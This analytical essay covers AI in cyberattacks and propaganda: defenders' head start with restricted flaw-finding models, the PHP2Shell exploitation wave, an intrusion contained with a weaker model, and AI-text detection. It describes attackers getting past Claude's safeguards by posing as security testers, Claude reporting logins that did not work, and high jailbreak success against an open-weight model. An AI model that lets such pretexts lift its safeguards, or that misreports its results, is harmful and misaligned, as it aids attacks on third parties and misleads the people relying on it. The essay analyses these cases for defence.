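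All of this assumes that attackers have to find flaws themselves. They can also learn about flaws from published fixes, as the Firefox attacks showed. If the defender has found 90 flaws and 60% are fixed in the field, 36 are still open. If all 36 have published fixes that users haven't installed, an attacker can learn about every one of them from the fixes. With the 5 that only the attacker found, that makes 41 usable flaws instead of 23.

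### Do different searchers find the same flaws?

The older evidence suggested little overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a 2005 argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that attackers are unlikely to have found any given flaw that a defender finds. If so, looking for flaws does little to deprive attackers of the ones they have. The most sophisticated study of rediscovery available in 2019 supported him, though not conclusively. But the model also predicts low overlap when both sides have found only a small share of the flaws, as human searchers probably had. The older evidence therefore doesn't show what happens when AI models search the same code much more thoroughly.

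Within two days of Glasswing's launch, the security company AISLE tested whether weaker models could find the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. AISLE sells its own flaw-finding system, so it has a commercial reason to show that defenders don't need Anthropic's model. Fort, its founder and chief scientist, took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight cheap models, most of them open-weight.

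All eight models found the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that was a centerpiece of Anthropic's announcement. One uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, because it involves several numerical conditions that seem to rule each other out. One small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, worked out the whole problem and proposed roughly the fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Kimi K2 worked out most of it. The others missed essential parts, and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, labeled the code safe.

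AISLE chose the code for the models to examine, which was arguably the hard part. An operating system has millions of lines of code, and a model that recognizes a flaw in one short function might never have picked out that function itself. Some prompts also hinted at what to consider. Fort concedes that the results are an upper bound on what these models would achieve alone. But he argues that a well-designed system narrows the search before it has a model check for flaws, and that Anthropic's system does this too, by ranking files according to how exposed they are to attack.

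That reply is fair, but AISLE didn't test the combination. Its best evidence is its own record. Since mid-2025 its system has found more than 180 externally validated flaws in over 30 projects, including all 12 fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and says other models often did better. This record shows that defenders could find serious flaws before Mythos Preview existed, but not that the small models in the April test could have found them.

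A reader, Chase Brower, gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both the vulnerable and the repaired code. They found the real flaw every time, but also reported a flaw in the repaired code in 12 of 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right about both versions every time. A model that reports a flaw in nearly all code will also flag nearly all the vulnerable code, so the perfect detection scores mean less than they first seemed to.

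Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work in a large program. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain flaws. A model that catches all ten but also flags 5% of the rest produces about 500 false alarms. Fort blames false alarms like these for the end of the bug bounty program at curl, a common tool for transferring data. AISLE again answers that the surrounding system has to catch the errors, for instance by checking whether a suspected flaw makes the program crash.

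Attackers can run such checks too, on their own copy of the software, and a false alarm wastes only computing time. After the check, a defender still has to convince a maintainer, who has to write a fix that doesn't break anything else. An attacker has to build an exploit, and AISLE's models fell short at this. The FreeBSD exploit had to work within a tight space limit, and none of the models came up with Mythos Preview's solution. Several proposed others that looked plausible, but AISLE didn't test them. Fort suggests that this kind of inventiveness may be what sets Mythos Preview apart, and argues that defenders seldom need it.

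AISLE's tests used only flaws that Mythos Preview had already found, so they couldn't show whether weaker models find flaws that Mythos Preview misses. Another of Fort's experiments suggests that they may. He gave more than 25 models a short program that looks vulnerable but isn't. Several small open-weight models got it right, while most of the larger commercial ones got it wrong. GPT-OSS-120b, which did so well on the OpenBSD test, also got it wrong. Anthropic's newer models now get it right, and judging one short program is very different from searching an operating system. But if the ranking of models changes this much from task to task, a weaker model will probably find some flaws that a stronger one misses.

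Events since April also suggest that the overlap is incomplete. The lagging model in the Firefox attacks found a usable flaw that remained after months of searching with frontier models. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai said in August that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. They were in the same sorts of software that Glasswing had concentrated on, such as operating systems and browser engines. Z.ai's totals don't separate new flaws from those already reported, so it is impossible to tell how many Glasswing's partners already knew about.

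Comparing the two lists would help estimate what share of all flaws Glasswing had found. If the searches were independent and Glasswing had already reported 90% of the flaws Z.ai found in a program, it would probably have found about 90% of all the flaws there. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching and marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate would be too high if both models tended to find the same easy flaws, since the hard ones would then appear on neither list. Even so, a low overlap would be clear evidence that Glasswing had yet to find most of the flaws.

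Defenders can find more of the flaws that attackers would find by running several models, including the ones attackers use. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a software maker can search its code with the same model as an attacker. Two runs of a model don't find exactly the same flaws, but enough runs should find most of what an attacker would find with a similar budget. This works for companies that have the staff and money to do it, but it doesn't help software that nobody maintains.

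### How long the head start lasted

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks while it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments (Axios). Baptista and Chen note that the company's language closely echoed Glasswing's. They quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT license, which lets people use and change them with almost no restrictions.

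That release came a little under five months after Glasswing's launch. On September 17, CAISI published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On September 29, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, in a direct comparison, GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

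Z.ai's own results support this. It reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test of Chrome exploits. That is close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview, though Z.ai and CAISI may have used different setups. CAISI had measured only 32% for Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model in July. The last part of the gap therefore closed within weeks, and a defender who had extrapolated from July's models would have expected more time.

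The head start was probably shorter for finding flaws than for exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known vulnerabilities, beating the then-current Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, and it did less well on other security and coding tests. But the CyberGym result fits Fort's claim that Mythos Preview was never the only model that could find flaws. If he is right, Glasswing's real advantage was that attackers couldn't yet build exploits as easily for the flaws they found.

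Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about GLM-5.3, because a warning about a free rival makes its own restrictions look wise. Its researchers also reported that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts and never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. This comparison favors Anthropic's product and matters only for people who use GLM-5.3 through a service that keeps the safeguards in place. The finding about GLM-5.3's ability is easier to trust, because CAISI, which has no model to sell, ranked the model above every other open-weight model, and Z.ai's own benchmark results are consistent with that ranking.

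Five months was also the longest that defenders had to repair any flaw. Those who found one in April had until late August to get a fix onto users' machines, while those who found one in mid-August had about two weeks. If they found flaws at a steady rate, they had around ten weeks on average to fix each one. That is plenty of time for a browser that updates itself every week, but too little for equipment whose fixes take three months to arrive.

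The restriction also left most defenders out of the program. Fort worries that the emphasis on one restricted model makes an important defensive tool dependent on a single company's service, and that it could discourage organizations from starting with the models they can already get. A hospital or a provincial election office gained from Glasswing only if its suppliers took part and it installed their fixes.

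Defenders with the newest closed models have since had further head starts. Z.ai reports that Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Each head start gives defenders another few months to look for flaws that open-weight models can't yet exploit, but doesn't help with flaws they found earlier and still haven't fixed.

The end of the first head start didn't bring a visible wave of attacks. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument Blanco relays, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after the release of its weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The evidence is modest, since victims rarely learn which model an attacker used and a careful intruder may go unnoticed for months. Another possible explanation is that attackers already had more usable flaws than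 they could turn into successful break-ins.

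## PHP2Shell and the Hugging Face intrusion: what stands between a flaw and a breach

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers published fixes for two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on such a server without logging in. Poireault reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) that the flaws affected every version of PHP from the past decade. By the end of October, security companies had publicly reported about thirty successful attacks, although many people in the security industry had expected mass break-ins.

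### From a neglected flaw to an emergency

The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, says an outside audit found one of the two flaws in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, explains why nobody fixed it then. There was no known way to use the flaw to run commands on a server, and engineers worried that any fix could break existing programs, give attackers a new way to crash servers, or force changes on many third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus, and work on a fix stalled and restarted for months.

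In August 2026, an audit financed by OpenAI used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit the flaws in practice, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). A researcher at the security company Calif reported them to the foundation on August 11, and the foundation's security staff made the fix their top priority. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the flaws while auditing PHP. This suggests that people who search the same code with AI often find the same flaws, but the evidence is weak because some of these teams were working together.

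The foundation gave the fix in advance to large web hosts and other distributors, who agreed to keep it secret until the public release, 71 days after Calif's report. The secret began to leak in the last few days of this embargo. Rumors appeared on social media around October 19. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, and copies kept circulating after the company deleted it. On October 20 a forum user posted some details, and later said they hadn't known about the embargo (Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*).

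Early on October 21, before the official release, the security company Chainguard shipped software that contained the fix. Attackers could then study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of exploits already in circulation justified the early release. Barnes (2026) disagrees in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* and thinks the reports don't hold up.

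### When the attacks began, and whether any worked

The earliest known attempt came on October 17, four days before the fixes. It hit a honeypot, a decoy server that Amazon runs to study attackers. Amazon couldn't tell whether the attacker had stolen details of the flaws or found them independently. More attempts reached the decoys from about 2 a.m. GMT on October 21, twelve hours before the scheduled announcement. They varied enough that Amazon suspected several attackers. Amazon didn't know whether any of these early attempts would have worked on a real server.

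Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and millions by the end of the day. Amazon described the flaws as broadly exploited, but it was referring to attempts, not break-ins. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan hadn't seen a single break-in by October 22.

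On October 23, Unit 42, the research division of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell. It withdrew the claim two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in. On October 26, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws, but it was still unclear how widely (Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*).

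Better evidence came from Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity. Attackers took control of his decoy servers 35 times, and he could match each captured request to the program it started. He had set up the decoys to be easy to attack, so his results proved that attackers had working exploits but not that the exploits worked reliably elsewhere. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a successful attack on a real organization as of that afternoon.

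By then some real break-ins had probably already happened. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes two reports published by October 29. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, had counted at least six successful exploitations. Dream, another security company, had found a campaign that compromised 24 firewalls, mostly on October 23 and 24. These firewalls, which filter the traffic entering a network, ran PHP. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the total as 25 servers.

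Dream's evidence is fairly strong because it recovered the attacker's own exploit, scripts and logs, and the logs record successful break-ins. Dream blamed a Chinese group but couldn't determine how far the intruder had got. CISA declined to comment on the report. Most likely, attackers began trying before the fixes came out and broke into a small number of real systems within three days of the release. Other break-ins may remain undiscovered.

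### Why a flaw in so much software opened so few servers

PHP2Shell exploits have to manipulate a server's memory, and modern servers make that difficult. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) puts a program's code and data in different places in memory each time it starts. An attacker who guesses a location wrongly usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. To avoid guessing, the attacker must first make the server reveal a location. Busy servers also divide requests among several copies of the program, called workers, whereas Karimi's decoys had only one worker each. With several workers, the request that reveals a location and the request that uses it may reach different ones.

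Researchers got past these obstacles quickly. Matt Suiche of the security startup Tolmo told reporters that his team had built a working exploit in less than a day. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that another company, VulnCheck, had shown a way around ASLR by October 23. Dan Guido, who runs Trail of Bits, described an unreleased exploit that works on ordinary servers under load, with ASLR and several workers, and gives the attacker full control. So a dependable exploit is possible, but building one takes more skill than most senders of those millions of requests seem to have had.

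Servers also differ from one another. Nearly all of them had the same flaws, but an exploit written for one version of PHP on one kind of web server may fail on another. Section 1's calculation with 20 groups of identical machines suggests why these differences matter. If one exploit had worked on every PHP server, a single success would have given attackers access to most of the web. Because they had to adapt their exploit to each group of similar servers, they could break into only one group at a time.

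In the campaign that Dream found, the attacker used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find about 19,000 firewalls of one make, then narrowed the list to about 5,000. The attacker then kept only those in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that ran versions the exploit could handle, which left 240 targets. The attacker compromised 24 of them, or about one in 800 of the firewalls on the original list.

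PHP2Shell let the intruder run commands on a firewall, but the intruder needed another flaw, in Linux, to become the system's administrator and take full control. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the intruder left only a hidden program for getting back in later. The intruder concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to one US government-affiliated organization. One crashed and never came back online. According to Dream, the intruder probably obtained passwords, private keys and a full list of the organization's users and groups from the other.

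Defenders also moved quickly. Large web hosts could install the fix before most attackers knew about the flaws. French public administrations, the Dutch cybersecurity center and the University of Vienna took websites offline until they had installed the fix, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended some services. Filtering stopped many attacks on servers that were still vulnerable. Wordfence, a firewall for sites built with the publishing software WordPress, blocked more than 74,000 attack and probing attempts by October 22. Its maker protects over five million sites and hadn't confirmed a compromise on any of them.

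It is hard to say how much this response helped. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said that officials planning the release had expected attackers to move much faster. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits both the coordinated disclosure and luck, because the flaws were difficult to exploit. In December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of break-ins doesn't settle the question, because effective emergency measures would also have kept the number small. But the measures can't explain why attackers had so little success with unpatched servers, where the difficulty of exploiting the flaws probably mattered more.

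### The servers that won't get the fix

The maintainers fixed only PHP 8.2 and later, because they no longer support older versions. The security service VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or about 15%, reported an unsupported version. Only 85,000, less than 2%, reported one of the newest versions available before the emergency fixes. Researchers at the network equipment company Cisco estimated that roughly half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a patch.

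These figures measure different things. An address can host many websites, and VirusTotal's count of 758,000 addresses is a minimum because it covers only those that revealed their version. But some software vendors fix old versions themselves, so an unsupported version number doesn't prove that a server is vulnerable. PHP also runs inside products whose owners may not know it is there. Cisco and Oracle published lists of affected products, and customers had to wait for fixes or workarounds for each one.

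October's low count of break-ins is less reassuring because some servers remain without a fix. Their defenses don't change, so the capability needed to attack them stays the same while downloadable models improve. An attacker who couldn't adapt the exploit in October can try again with each new open-weight model. If a model can eventually adapt it to hundreds of configurations with little effort, the differences among servers will protect them much less.

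Even organizations with supported software may install fixes too slowly. Amazon argued after PHP2Shell that the usual deadlines of seven or 30 days for critical fixes assume attackers will take longer than they now do, and that organizations should set deadlines in hours. CISA gave US federal agencies until October 29, eight days after the release. Most of the attacks Dream found came two or three days after the release, so an agency could have met its deadline and still had a firewall compromised the previous weekend.

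Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone made a general version of this argument in August 2025, in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. They are concerned with what they call trailing-edge organizations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and install fixes slowly. Such an organization may have made a reasonable bet that attackers wouldn't bother with it. If an attack succeeds with probability p, earns the attacker V and costs c, it is worth making only when

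p × V > c.

Suppose a criminal could make $20,000 from a small company's data, and an attack works one time in 20. Each attempt is then worth $1,000 on average. If an attempt takes $3,000 of a skilled person's time, the company is safe without doing anything. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the company becomes a target, even though its defenses are no worse.

Murphy and Stone add that AI will let attackers build exploits sooner after a flaw becomes public. To be safe, slow organizations will therefore need to install fixes faster than even today's best defenders do. In *Tipping the Scales*, a September 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, Caleb Withers also warned that new AI capabilities could tip the balance toward attackers unless defenders prepare for them.

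PHP2Shell partly supports Murphy and Stone. Large organizations patched immediately, and Justin Timothy of the security company GuidePoint expected small and medium-sized businesses to suffer most. But the only campaign described in detail so far targeted government networks, not small firms that had become easier to attack. A usurper would also choose targets differently from a criminal. A provincial election office may hold nothing worth stealing and still be a target for a usurper, so the old assumption that nobody would attack it could be wrong even if AI never made attacks easier.

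### A competition in which defenders had to keep services running

*Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs*, an October 2025 study by Francesco Balassone, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, found better odds for defenders. The researchers ran 23 hacking matches between teams of AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer. Each team had to protect its own machine while breaking into its opponent's, and the researchers measured how often the agents succeeded at each task.

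| What the agents had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Break into the opponent's machine | 28.3% |
| Patch a flaw on their own machine | 54.3% |
| Patch a flaw and keep the service running | 23.9% |
| Patch a flaw, keep the service running and prevent every intrusion | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when any successful patch counted. When defenders also had to keep the service running, the differences between the two were no longer statistically significant. Balassone and colleagues took this as evidence against the common claim that AI favors attackers.

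The sample was too small to show that the two sides were equal. Two teams in 23 matches make 46 results, which would mean 13 successful break-ins and, by the strictest standard, seven complete defenses. A difference that large could easily be real. Breaking in is also only the first step of most attacks, so the two percentages don't measure equally complete successes. Because agents on both sides used the same framework, the matches also can't show how well a lagging model attacks a defender with a frontier model.

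The requirement to keep services running is still the most useful part of the study, because PHP's defenders had the same problem. The foundation failed to fix the flaw in 2024 largely because the possible fixes might have broken other software. In October, some organizations took their websites offline to keep intruders out. A university can do that for a day, but an election office can't easily do it on election day, when a usurper who wanted the site offline would get that result without having to break in.

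### How Hugging Face used a weaker model to contain stronger ones

Besides patching flaws, defenders can stop an attack by catching an intruder who has already got in. In July 2026, frontier models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open-weight models for download. The attackers had the stronger models, but the company's defenders contained the intrusion with the help of GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that AISI had found to be four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

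This is possible partly because the defender may need only one good clue to catch an intruder who has to avoid notice at every step. Suppose the intruder must take 20 actions inside the network, and each has a 10% chance of raising an alarm that someone recognizes. The chance of at least one such alarm is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The defender then has to act before the intruder finishes, which may be hard when the intruder is an AI model that works through the night.

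Containing an intruder also takes different skills from breaking in. Defenders have to work out which accounts and machines the intruder has used, cut them off, and replace any passwords or keys it may have copied. Much of this work is reading and connecting large numbers of log entries. The defenders already control the network, so they can disconnect a machine without finding a flaw in it. A model that stalled a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack may still be able to reconstruct what an attacker did.

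An open-weight model has practical advantages for investigating an intrusion. Investigators have to show the model the intruder's commands and malicious code, and a closed model's safeguards may mistake their questions for an attempt to attack someone. They can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. They can also run it on their own machines, so logs containing passwords and customer data don't have to leave the company. Neither advantage depends on how close the model is to the frontier.

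But a weaker model can make serious mistakes in an investigation. If it overlooks one stolen key, the intruder can come back, and if it wrongly suspects a healthy machine, the defenders may shut down a service unnecessarily. Extra computing power may not make up for this. *Beyond Success Rate*, a paper that compares AI attack with AI investigation, reportedly found that more computation helps attackers more than it helps investigators. If that holds generally, a well-funded attacker would gain more from running a model for longer than an equally well-funded defender would.

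Containment also requires someone to monitor for intruders. The organization in Dream's report had apparently not removed its intruder, who Dream thought probably still had access to the internal network. A small organization without security staff can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face can, but it may have no useful logs and nobody to act on the model's findings.

### Evidence of attacks that AI runs

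In early October, Nathan Lambert pointed to the lack of serious attacks tied to GLM-5.3 as part of a broader argument that open-weight models have so far caused much less harm than people predicted. PHP2Shell could have proved him wrong within weeks, but no mass break-ins followed, even though attackers had public fixes for flaws in most of the web and downloadable models could already turn such fixes into exploits for Firefox.

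Dream's report somewhat weakens the argument. It found signs that the attacker had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had used DeepSeek and Kimi. The Hacker News calls the exploit AI-assisted. DeepSeek and Kimi are available both as open-weight models and as online services, so the attacker may have used the services instead of downloading the models. Claude Code can also run other companies' models. The evidence therefore connects AI to a serious attack but doesn't establish which model did what, or whether the attacker could have managed without AI.

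Better evidence that AI can run much of an attack comes from a case involving a closed model. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign in which a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be security testers. Claude also made things up, for instance by reporting logins that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

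Anthropic could see that campaign because the attackers were using its service, and it closed their accounts. Google reported further AI-run attacks in November 2026. When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, investigators have only the traces left behind, like those in Dream's report, so public reports will tend to undercount such attacks. That is a reason to treat Lambert's observation with some caution. But the undercount can't explain why so few PHP servers are known to have been breached, because victims and security companies can detect a break-in without knowing which model the attacker used.

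## DC Weekly: producing propaganda and detecting it

DC Weekly looked like a small American news site, with a professional layout, new stories every day and a staff of fictional journalists. In December 2023 the BBC, working with researchers at Clemson University, revealed that the site was part of a Russian influence operation. The operators took most of the articles from other outlets, probably to make the site look real. They mixed in more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One accused President Zelensky of buying luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

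About three months before the BBC's report, the operators started using AI to rewrite the articles they took. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used this switch to measure how AI affected a real propaganda operation.

### What changed when the site adopted GPT-3

Until September 20, 2023, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from the hyperpartisan US site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched stories that other outlets had published the same day. One article contained a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so the operators were apparently using a model about three years old, even though OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. Notes in other articles show they had asked for a cynical tone toward the US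 government and NATO. They also had AI score possible source articles by importance.

Wack and colleagues collected nearly everything on the site before its exposure and analyzed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The operators had posted less than usual in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before those months as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

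To measure the range of topics, they had software estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of the mix:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. H is zero if the whole article is about one topic and grows as the shares even out. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it rose whatever number of topics the researchers chose, from 4 to 48. This is an odd way to measure a site's range, since it averages how mixed each article is. A site with 28 articles on 28 different subjects would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence. With AI, the operators could translate Russian state media and give mainstream American stories the slant they wanted, where before they had relied on a few sites that already had it. They also published more about guns, crime and international news, and the increase in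 guns and crime wasn't just a side effect of covering the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

The researchers then tested whether readers found the rewritten articles less convincing. They picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to 880 American adults, who rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible the site seemed. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older ones did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

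The survey used only ten articles from each period, so it could have missed a modest loss of persuasiveness. But the comparison was demanding for GPT-3, because professional partisan outlets wrote the older articles. The study also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of anything else the operators changed in September, such as their budget or staff, and nobody outside the operation knows what it cost.

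Even so, an old model was good enough for this job. Any of today's leading open-weight models writes far better than GPT-3, so for this kind of propaganda it makes no difference whether the attacker is four months or a year behind the frontier. An attacker may not even need a leading model. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which small open-weight models on ordinary computers cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voices of invented people.

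This could save a lot of labor. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran the best-known campaign around the 2016 US election, had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. DC Weekly averaged about 650 a week over the eight months. Its articles were copies or rewrites, though, and the agency's staff also ran hundreds of pages, accounts and groups.

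### Why one text is hard to judge

If software could reliably recognize AI-written text, platforms could flag most of this output. A detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also flags more human text. Researchers summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one, counting ties as half. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

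*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proved a limit on the AUROC of any detector, which depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine-written text falls in the set and the probability that a human-written one does. One such set is all posts under 20 words with no spelling mistakes. TV is 0 if people and the model write exactly alike and 1 if they never produce the same text.

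The texts that a detector flags are one such set. So the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by TV at most. Adding this up over all thresholds gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Even the best possible detector would rate a machine text as more likely to be machine-written than a human text only about two times in three.

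On a large platform where few posts are machine-written, most flagged posts could come from innocent people. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, and the platform will tolerate flagging 1% of human posts. With a TV of 0.2, it can catch at most 21% of the machine posts, or 2,100. It would also flag 9,900 human posts, more than four in five of all those flagged.

The theorem doesn't give a value for TV, and there are too many possible texts to measure it directly. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models improve, and they found this trend in artificial data and in GPT-2 models of increasing size. The trend may not hold for chatbots, which companies train to be helpful rather than to pass for human, and which can have recognizable patterns in their writing. But attackers can remove those patterns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes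 operators who told ChatGPT not to use em dashes or took them out afterward, in one case leaving a garbled article on a Ghanaian news site.

Attackers can also have a second model reword the text, several times if necessary. When Sadasivan and colleagues did this, the share of AI texts that one OpenAI detector caught fell from 100% to 60%, at a 1% false alarm rate. The experiments used language models from 2023 or earlier, so such scores are a poor guide to current detectors.

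A platform with a perfect detector of AI text would still have to work out which posts were propaganda, because many people use AI to polish their posts or to write in a second language.

### Why many texts are easier

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that defenders seldom have to judge from a single text. A social media account may have hundreds of posts, and small differences from human writing add up across them.

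For example, suppose a model's posts differ from people's in only one habit, which appears in 60% of the model's posts and 40% of people's. TV is then 0.2, so a detector that judges single posts can catch at most 21% of machine posts with 1% false alarms. If the posts are independent, a detector that checks 100 posts from each account and flags those with the habit in at least 52 catches about 96% of machine-run accounts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

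In the formula that Chakraborty and colleagues derive, the number of texts needed to reach an AUROC of A grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A)).

If a better model halves the total variation distance between human and AI text, the defender needs four times as many texts. Detection becomes impossible only if that distance is exactly zero. In one experiment, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two texts from the same source instead of one.

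Detection is harder in practice than in theory, where the defender knows exactly how the attacker's model writes. A platform can download the same open-weight model, but not a private version that the attacker has retrained on real people's posts. Posts from one account also tend to resemble one another, so each new one adds less information. And a person may write some of an account's posts and edit the rest.

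An attacker can also spread 100 posts over 100 accounts. The platform then has to work out which accounts belong together before it can combine their texts, so tracing networks of accounts matters more than judging what any one of them wrote. But new accounts have few followers, and an account has to keep posting to build an audience, which gives the platform more to analyze.

### What gives a campaign away

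OpenAI has an advantage over the platforms because it can see what its users type. In one campaign in its February 2026 report, operators in several countries defended the leader of an alleged Russian cult who had been arrested in Argentina. A user in Pakistan pasted in the campaign's instructions, including a demand that each fake account post 20 times a day. Another group of users posed as a Hong Kong consultancy but typed in the simplified characters of mainland China, mostly during mainland office hours.

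Operators also expose themselves when they use ChatGPT for internal work reports. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that OpenAI traced to China, which posted about subjects such as data centers. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users had ChatGPT polish work reports that discussed how they were avoiding detection. In October OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them create campaign content with it (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026)).

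All of this disappears if the attacker runs an open-weight model privately. The AI company then has no prompts, login times, network addresses or billing details to examine, and no account to ban. The model won't refuse requests either, once the attacker has removed its safeguards. One Chinese case in the February report shows how much detection depends on the attacker's carelessness. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. If the user had edited the reports with one of those models, OpenAI would probably have learned none of this.

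Propaganda campaigns leave evidence on social media and news sites whichever model the attacker uses. The cult leader's fake Argentine news pages had Facebook registration dates within two days of each other, and Facebook listed managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan for some of them. In a Russian campaign in Africa, many articles carried the byline of Dr. Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen. Investigators, who had started with a tip from Facebook's owner, Meta, found no trace of him in the university's library, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg.

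Links between campaigns are often less certain. OpenAI noticed that an X account had posted both a cartoon of President Trump made by OpenAI's model and images from an earlier Chinese operation, but didn't consider this proof of a connection.

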